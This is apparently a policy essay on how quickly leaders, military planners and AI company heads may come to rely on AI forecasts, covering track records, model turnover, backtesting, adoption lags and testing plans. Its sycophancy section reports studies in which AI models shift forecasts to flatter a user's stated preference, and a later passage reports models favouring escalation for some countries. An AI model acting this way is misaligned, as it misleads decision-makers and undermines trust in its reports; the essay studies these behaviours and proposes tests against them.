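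Ministers rarely check advice themselves and instead ask someone they trust. For AI advice, that could be an aide who knows the model well. In the case of the export ban, the aide would ask the model the question in several ways, look up the precedents, ask what evidence would change the forecast, and then tell the minister how far to rely on it. Enthoven did much the same for McNamara when he made the Army explain where its missile figures came from.

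CSET proposes a related post in military units, the Responsible AI Officer. This officer would spread knowledge of AI within the unit and report mishaps to a higher authority. The officer would oversee how the system is used, while the minister's aide would have to judge its advice on a particular decision. The record of mishaps would help both of them.

An aide can spread trust in an AI advisor quickly, but that trust may be misplaced. The minister may believe a forecast because the aide has been loyal for ten years, which is not evidence that the model is accurate. An aide who brought the system into the ministry will find it hard to admit that it has become unreliable, and one who hopes for promotion may soften an unwelcome forecast. No experiment seems to have tested whether such aides improve leaders' decisions. A ministry could find out by scoring both the model's original forecasts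 and the aide's revisions. If the revisions do worse for a year, someone other than the aide should tell the minister.

### Records that belong to retired models

A new AI model can replace an old one before leaders have many results to judge the old one by. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and released the successor, Fable 5.1, about three months later. A ministry scoring ten forecasts a month would have had about 30 results for Fable 5 by then. Slow publication also makes comparisons of models less useful. Air University Press accepted Perry's comparison in May 2025 and published it in March 2026, when his readers were already choosing among newer models.

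A newer model isn't always a better forecaster, either. Metaculus gave dozens of models the same prompt in its spring tournament. Using the same news service, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6. The gap may be chance, but these results give a ministry no reason to assume that the newer model forecasts better.

A ministry can respond by testing each new model on past events, giving it only documents from before a certain date and asking what happened next. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) does this with 230 events reserved for testing, and withholds the outcomes and market prices from the model. A set of 350 such questions could give a new model a provisional track record within days.

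In a test on past events, however, the model shouldn't have access to the outcomes. It may have learned them in training, or it may find them on a web page updated after the event. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* controlled for what the model could already know when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and it relied heavily on market prices. The newest models are the hardest to test this way because their training data run almost to the present, which leaves few past events that the data don't cover.

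The ministry can also keep a record for its whole procedure, including how staff word the questions, which sources the system searches, how it combines several models and what the aide checks. Cassi AI, whose system led ForecastBench in July 2026, has a similar procedure. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the company improved the parts but kept the overall design much the same.

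If the procedure uses five models and one changes, most of its record should still apply. If it depends on a single model, the record is much weaker evidence about the replacement, and the ministry should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months. To do that, it needs a contract that stops the supplier from switching off the old version during that time.

### From frequent questions to rare ones

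An AI advisor can build a track record fastest by forecasting questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme, for example, includes a tournament that runs every two weeks. But a minister may make one decision in five years that could start a war, and an excellent score for forecasting quarterly car deliveries is weak evidence that the AI would give good advice on that decision.

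Results from human forecasters hint at how well forecasting skill carries over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters kept up with specialists in the specialists' own fields, so their records were some evidence of skill there, but not a reason to ignore the specialists. The finding covers only questions that could be answered within three years.

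Ministries can narrow the gap by asking short-term questions about events that could lead to the larger outcome. Before a sanctions crisis, they could ask whether the rival government will summon the ambassador within 30 days, or restrict exports of a particular mineral by the end of the quarter. An advisor that does well on fifty such questions has shown some understanding of that government, but that understanding may not hold when the rival's leaders fear for their survival.

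This uncertainty also gives leaders an easy excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies were putting money into the idea, decided that such systems weren't good at this kind of question. He may have been right, but he admitted that he had rejected the first forecast that seriously challenged his views. A minister can guard against this by deciding which kinds of question an AI's track record covers before seeing its answer.

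### An advisor that agrees with its user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Fortune (2026) reports that all 11 leading AI systems tested in a study in *Science* showed some sycophancy.

Leaders may trigger sycophancy more often than other users because people who reach high office often sound certain. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how models responded to questions and to statements that made the same claim. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Models also agreed more when the user sounded more certain.

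It is less clear whether models defer to rank itself. An earlier study found that models agreed only slightly more with users who described themselves as experts. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that this study measured the effect of claimed skill, and that institutional authority, such as a board-certified doctor's, has more effect on medical questions. Nobody appears to have tested a model that has been told it is advising a president.

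An AI advisor that remembers its user may be more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models information about the user usually increased their agreement with the user, though not for GPT-5.1. A leader's personal AI assistant would hold years of such information.

Even if models flattered everyone equally, flattery would do more damage when the user is a senior leader. A student who gets bad advice will soon meet a teacher who disagrees, but a minister's staff may already hesitate to object, and a forecast that supports the minister gives them another reason to keep quiet. TechTarget likewise argues that an agreeable chatbot can make a chief executive's weak assumption look like objective analysis. In the armed forces, flattery could lead to a bad target or plan. Jonathan Kwik's article *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examines that danger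 and recommends better design and better training.

### Reversing the stated preference

A ministry can test for sycophancy by changing only what the user appears to want. An aide opens three new conversations and gives the same facts about an export ban in each. The aide states no preference in the first, says that the minister favours the ban in the second, and says that the minister opposes it in the third. Because a model's answers vary even when the prompt is the same, the aide repeats each version ten times and averages the forecasts for each version.

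| What the model reads | Chance of retaliation (invented) |
|---|---|
| No preference | 60% |
| The minister favours the ban | 45% |
| The minister opposes the ban | 70% |

The minister's wishes don't affect how the rival will react, so the forecasts should be the same, but here they differ by 25 points. A minister who would drop the ban if the risk were above 50% would go ahead with it after saying they liked it, but drop it after asking neutrally.

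Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, ran a large test of this kind on 17 models. They asked each model 30 times whether an everyday choice was good or bad and kept the topics on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. Then, in a new conversation, they stated a preference opposite to the model's usual answer. The models reversed their answers between 5% and 56% of the time. More capable models reversed less often, and all eight commercial models did so at most 17.5% of the time.

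Those rates are an imperfect guide to strategic advice. Some reversals are probably chance, since a model could qualify while giving the opposite answer one time in five. Others may be reasonable, because whether a hobby is good for someone depends partly on whether they like it. Neither reason would excuse reversals in forecasts of another government's behaviour, but nobody has published comparable rates for such forecasts.

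An advisor should still change its answer when it receives relevant new information. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts switches from right to wrong separately from switches from wrong to right. The aide can count both kinds using past cases whose outcomes are known, first by objecting without giving a reason and then by supplying a relevant embassy report. The forecast should change in response to the report but not the unexplained objection. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also recommends changing the order of the options, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

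If a model fails, telling it not to be sycophantic doesn't help much. UK AISI got better results by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. An aide can do the same by hand, in a fresh conversation that includes the facts but leaves out the minister's opinion. For example, "I'm convinced they won't retaliate" becomes "How likely are they to retaliate?"

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to replies that are too discouraging or dismissive. A minister could mistake such discouragement for independence. The reversal test can catch this too. If the forecast of retaliation rises whenever the minister favours a ban, the model is still responding to the minister's preference rather than to evidence about the rival.

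## How long is the delay likely to be, and is a shorter one better?

A ministry that scored ten forecasts a month would need about a year to choose sensibly between an AI model and its own experts. Some leaders haven't waited for any track record, and some institutions will probably take much longer than a year even if it is excellent. Researchers disagree about which of these will be typical.

### Reasons to expect decades

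The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building a product with it, getting people to use the product, and changing organisations so that they can use it well. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models doesn't produce an equally sudden change in how people work.

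Their evidence on high-stakes decisions comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because newer ones are harder to test. The company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

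Narayanan and Kapoor also point to electricity. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. A foreign ministry might face a similar delay. It can give the sanctions department a chatbot in a day, but it also has to decide who asks the questions, who may overrule the answers, and what to do when the AI's advice conflicts with the ambassador's.

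Narayanan and Kapoor added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that access to AI is a poor measure of its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. But the guide reports that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically, so that people no longer had to change their habits. Leaders could come to use AI advice just as quickly if their aides put AI forecasts in the papers that leaders already read.

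### Reasons to expect months

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replied that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT between patients. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

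The two surveys may have included different doctors, and "clinical decisions" is a much broader category than second opinions. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a treatment.

The AI Futures Project's political example is the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that officials might have used AI to set the rates, which matched a formula that four popular chatbots gave when asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied this but wouldn't say who calculated the rates. The match is weak evidence, since an official in a hurry could have thought of the same simple formula. But the AI Futures Project is right that hours of use don't measure influence, because a staff member could have got the whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

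These arguments mostly apply to different steps of adoption. A minister can decide alone to start consulting a chatbot, so the AI Futures Project is probably right about how quickly that will happen. A ministry can't add AI forecasts to every sanctions proposal until its lawyers, security officials and budget staff all agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for this second step. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they still list changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation among the things that slow AI's economic impact.

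Narayanan may not expect chief executives to be slow to rely on AI, though. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, he has described a foreseeable future in which they could leave most big decisions to it.

### Is the US government falling behind?

Vaintrob, the Forethought researcher, argued in April 2025 that the US government was adopting AI more slowly than private companies and that the gap would probably grow. Job advertisements from private employers were four times as likely to involve AI as those from public employers. A fixed delay also matters more as progress speeds up. If the best AI becomes twice as capable every year, a government one year behind is using AI half as capable as the best. If capability doubles every six months, the same delay leaves it with AI a quarter as capable.

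Vaintrob warned of two outcomes. In one, which the essay calls "state capacity collapse", the government becomes too ineffective to deal with the problems AI creates, and AI companies are left to regulate themselves. In the other, agencies put off using AI until a crisis and then adopt it in a rush. By then the systems would be more powerful and the suppliers fewer, so agencies would have less bargaining power, and they would have no time for testing. Vaintrob therefore thinks steady adoption now is much safer.

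Readers raised several objections in the comments on the essay:

- A government that depends on AI companies may be reluctant to regulate them.
- Government contracts bring those companies money, which could speed up the development of dangerous systems.
- Politicians lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the ability, and better software won't change that.
- The essay offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer.
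- Outsiders can't do much to prepare for a rushed adoption, because agencies would still have to approve their tools and train staff during the crisis.

The objection about dependence seems the most serious, although a government with no AI expertise would depend on its suppliers even more. The objection about money is weaker because private customers bring AI companies far more revenue than governments do. The objection about political will is partly right. An AI's forecast of disaster won't persuade a minister who doesn't want to restrict a dangerous model, but a willing minister still needs staff who can tell whether the company is obeying the rules.

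A conspicuous failure could make agencies want more AI. If foreign hackers broke into government computers, for example, a president might demand AI defences within weeks. A failure caused by AI probably wouldn't have that effect.

The study that Brookings published a year after Vaintrob's essay has evidence for both sides. Federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, and the number of agencies reporting any rose from 21 to 41. Clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase, but growth this large suggests that the government hasn't stopped adapting. However, most of the uses with a known status were still pilots or hadn't started, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The 11 small agencies that reported had only 60 uses in total.

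Brookings also found early signs of haste. More than 85% of the high-impact systems that agencies were already using lacked some of the required information about risk management. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Agencies are using more AI while hiring few people who could check it. This looks more like Vaintrob's rushed adoption than a collapse, and it has begun without a crisis.

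The study reveals little about the military's use of AI, because the Defense Department doesn't have to report it. It also leaves out leaders' private use of chatbots, which spread much faster than agencies' official systems. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Britain's technology secretary, Sweden's prime minister and the American president had all asked a chatbot questions.

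### How long each group might take

Nobody has the data to calculate how long leaders will take to rely on AI, so the ranges below are judgements. They count from December 2026, which is a reasonable start because several AI systems had matched the best human forecasters by July. Each range should have roughly a 70% chance of being right.

"Regular consultation" here means that more than half of the group ask AI about strategic decisions at least once a month, directly or through a close aide. "Institutional reliance" means that AI advice is a normal part of making major decisions and sometimes changes them.

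| Group | Regular consultation | Institutional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | 0–1 years | 1–4 years |
| Military planners | 1–3 years | 2–7 years |
| Political leaders | 0–3 years | 4–12 years |

Heads of AI companies have the newest models and need nobody's approval to use them. Many may already consult AI every month, although the public evidence is mostly a few remarks and posts from 2025. Institutions will probably take longer to rely on AI advice because they need evidence that it is good. In the *TASTE* test, the best model's choices between research proposals were barely distinguishable from guessing. A board that has to defend a merger to investors will also want more than a model's opinion.

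**Military planners** work in organisations that can order their staff to adopt software. GenAI.mil spread through the Pentagon within months, but planners also need good models on secret networks. The range for institutional reliance is based on two American precedents. Claude was used in a war about fifteen months after a commercial agreement, and Project Maven took almost seven years to get from a memo to the airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Both involved targeting, which is easier to check than a campaign plan. Armed forces with less money may take longer.

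**Political leaders** could already meet the test for regular consultation without anyone knowing, since most have good reasons to keep it quiet. As a rough comparison, the share of British executives who didn't use AI nearly halved in less than a year, though many of the new users probably began with emails. Institutional reliance should take political leaders the longest. Systems analysis took about ten years to reach the top of the Pentagon, even with a determined defence secretary behind it. AI needs less preparation, so the range starts at four years, but the procedure also has to survive elections and the fear of blame.

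Past forecasts are a reason not to trust these ranges too much. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) describes a 2018 RAND study which reasoned that an AI could be an advisor in nuclear affairs by 2040. By 2025, a president was already asking a chatbot about a military operation. The study could still be right about when AI advice will be good enough for nuclear strategy, but leaders may start asking for advice much earlier.

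### How many decisions will come too soon?

The length of the delay matters only in relation to when leaders make the important decisions. Suppose that these decisions fall evenly over a period of W years and that leaders begin to rely on AI advice after a lag of L years. The share of decisions they take without it is:

L ÷ W, or 100% if L is longer than W

If the lag is two years, leaders make 40% of the decisions without AI advice in a five-year period and all of them in a two-year period.

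| Lag (L) | Decisions over 5 years | Decisions over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% without advice | 50% without advice |
| 2 years | 40% | 100% |
| 4 years | 80% | 100% |

Shortening the lag doesn't always help. Cutting it from four years to two halves the share of unadvised decisions if the decision period is five years, but makes no difference if the period is two. If the decisions about advanced AI come that soon, reforms that bring institutional reliance forward from 2034 to 2030 will be too late to help with them, and leaders will have to use whatever advice they can get informally.

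The estimates of W differ as much as those of L. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's large effects will take decades. Over 20 years, a two-year lag would affect only 10% of the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who mix the two views may end up with an inconsistent one.

But one mixture is consistent, and it is the most worrying. AI companies could improve their models quickly by using AI in their own research, while ministries took ten years to change their procedures. W would then be short and L long. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks come mostly from using AI in the world, which happens slowly and gives governments time. That is fairly reassuring about jobs, but less so about the release of a dangerous model, because a company can decide to release one whether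 or not any ministry has adopted AI.

The formula also weights every decision equally. Early decisions may matter more, since the first agreement between two governments on limiting AI could shape all later ones. If importance falls steadily to zero over the five years, a two-year lag covers 64% of the total importance instead of 40%. If importance instead rises steadily from zero, because the most dangerous systems come last, the same lag covers only 16%.

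A crisis could shorten the lag. If one came after a year and leaders began relying on AI immediately, they would make only 20% of their decisions over five years without AI advice. But they would be learning to use the advice during the crisis, when mistakes are likely to be worst. The formula also counts any reliance on AI as an improvement, which is the main point in dispute between those who want leaders to hurry and those who don't.

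### What leaders could gain from speed

Leaders make many mistakes without AI, some because their advisors agree with one another too easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that an AI assistant could help in a crisis by proposing unusual ideas, arguing against the favoured plan, or checking that leaders had considered every major alternative. Tired officials who all believe that a rival won't retaliate may not want to challenge the minister. An AI has no career to protect, so the minister can ask it to make the best case that the officials are wrong.

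Considering a counter-argument could take time, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that a government which slows down may end up always reacting to its adversary. Ten minutes' delay would rarely do much harm when a minister is deciding on sanctions, but it could when a missile is incoming.

Vaintrob argues for adopting AI quickly mainly so that governments remain able to govern. If AI companies use AI for lobbying and legal work while regulators don't, the companies will be able to produce arguments faster than officials can check them. Officials also need time to train staff and update their systems, so they can't put off adopting AI until they need it.

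The benefit of a shorter delay depends on what the AI would replace. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The public tests up to July 2026 didn't refute this, since they showed the best AI systems roughly level with superforecasters. A minister with an experienced team of forecasters would lose little by waiting. But hardly any minister has one, and a team that takes a week to answer can't help with a decision due the same day.

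### What leaders could lose from speed

Errors are the most obvious risk of relying on AI too soon, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. The models may also have biases that a leader can't see in a single answer. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a test of eight language models on foreign policy questions. Some, including Gemini 1.5, tended to recommend escalation, while others, including Claude and GPT, were more likely to recommend reducing the conflict. All eight recommended escalation more often for the United States, Britain and France than for China.

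Companies have since replaced those models, so we can learn little from the results about which of today's models is too aggressive. But the results show why a ministry should test each new model. If two rival governments followed biased advice, each might also misread the other's moves.

Reliance on AI advice could be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could make people's blind spots worse, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Even accurate advice can be too long to use, such as forty pages for a president who has fifteen minutes to decide.

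Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, also warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". For example, a minister who believes that the rival government is bluffing might ask how to exploit the bluff. The model would produce a careful plan based on that belief, and the minister might read the plan as evidence that the belief was right.

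Human advisors flatter leaders too, but leaders usually know that an ambitious aide wants to please them. They may not suspect the same of a computer. A ministry can test a model for flattery by reversing the preference in the question, but that won't catch a false assumption that appears in every version unless somebody notices it and asks about it directly. The Carnegie Endowment's assistant uses the same technology to argue against the favoured plan, but the leaders who most need to hear such arguments are probably the least likely to ask for them.

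Dependence on suppliers is harder to reverse than a bad forecast. Brookings found that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the fully deployed AI systems whose origins the agencies described. If a ministry lets its own sanctions experts go because an AI does their work, it can't easily refuse when the supplier raises the price or changes the model. A supplier's conflict of interest is greatest in decisions about AI itself, because a government deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies might be taking advice from a model one of them built.

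Senior policy advisors are also divided. When the Harvard economist Jason Furman made assertions in October 2026 about what AI could do in policymaking, other veterans of economic policy replied that they saw dangers in relying on it too much (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*).

### When a year's wait is worth it

Whether leaders should wait depends on what they do in the meantime. Suppose that a government makes 20 important decisions a year. Untested AI advice would improve 10% of them and make 8% worse, for a net gain of 2%. After a year of testing, officials would know which questions the model answers badly and could ignore it on those. The share it makes worse would fall to 3%, and the net gain would rise to 7%. (These figures are invented, and they treat each improvement and each mistake as equally large.)

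| Important decisions last for | Rely at once | Test for a year, then rely | Wait a year without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The table gives the net number of decisions the advice improves. Testing first is better if the important decisions continue for more than about 1.4 years. Waiting without testing is never better than starting at once, because the government learns nothing by waiting.

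That changes if early mistakes do much more harm than early successes do good. If one piece of bad advice could start a war, untested advice might do more harm than good even if it improved more decisions than it spoiled. Leaders would then be right to wait even if they weren't testing the advice, although testing it would be wiser.

### Preparing now and relying later

Governments don't have to choose one speed for everything. They can quickly get the tools approved, the staff trained and the forecasts scored, while holding back on letting the advice decide anything important. A foreign ministry could do this in the coming year by:

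1. getting at least two suppliers' models onto its secret network
2. having them forecast the results of real decisions, without showing the minister the answers
3. writing down in advance what score, on which kinds of question, would justify using the advice
4. rehearsing a crisis in which the model is wrong, and another in which it is unavailable

Setting the passing score in advance matters because people tend to lower their standards under pressure. It also stops officials who dislike the system from continuing to ask for one more year of evidence after it has passed.

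In case agencies adopt AI in a rush, Vaintrob proposes emergency teams of AI experts they could borrow and a short list of mistakes to avoid. A government could give the experts security clearances and practice on its systems beforehand, which would address much of the readers' reasonable objection that outside help takes too long to approve. Vaintrob also recommends safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis. An agency under pressure might still follow a rule that two people must check the source of any AI-assisted report before a military operation, but it would skip a 60-page review.

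The main weakness of this plan is that leaders may not wait. Once ministers have access to a good model, they will be tempted to ask it about the current crisis, even if the ministry is still waiting for a certain score. Vaintrob concedes that even steady adoption could make officials want more automation than they can safely handle. But keeping the official system away from ministers wouldn't prevent early reliance, because they could go back to the consumer chatbots on their phones.

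The balance also differs between the three groups. Most ministries should speed up, because they have barely begun the testing that would make reliance safe. American military planners may need to slow down, because they have been ordered to use AI before there is public evidence that it improves campaign plans. People outside an AI company can do little to delay its chief executive's use of the company's own models. But the board could require a record of what the chief executive asked before a major decision and, unless the question is too secret to share, have someone put it to a competitor's model.
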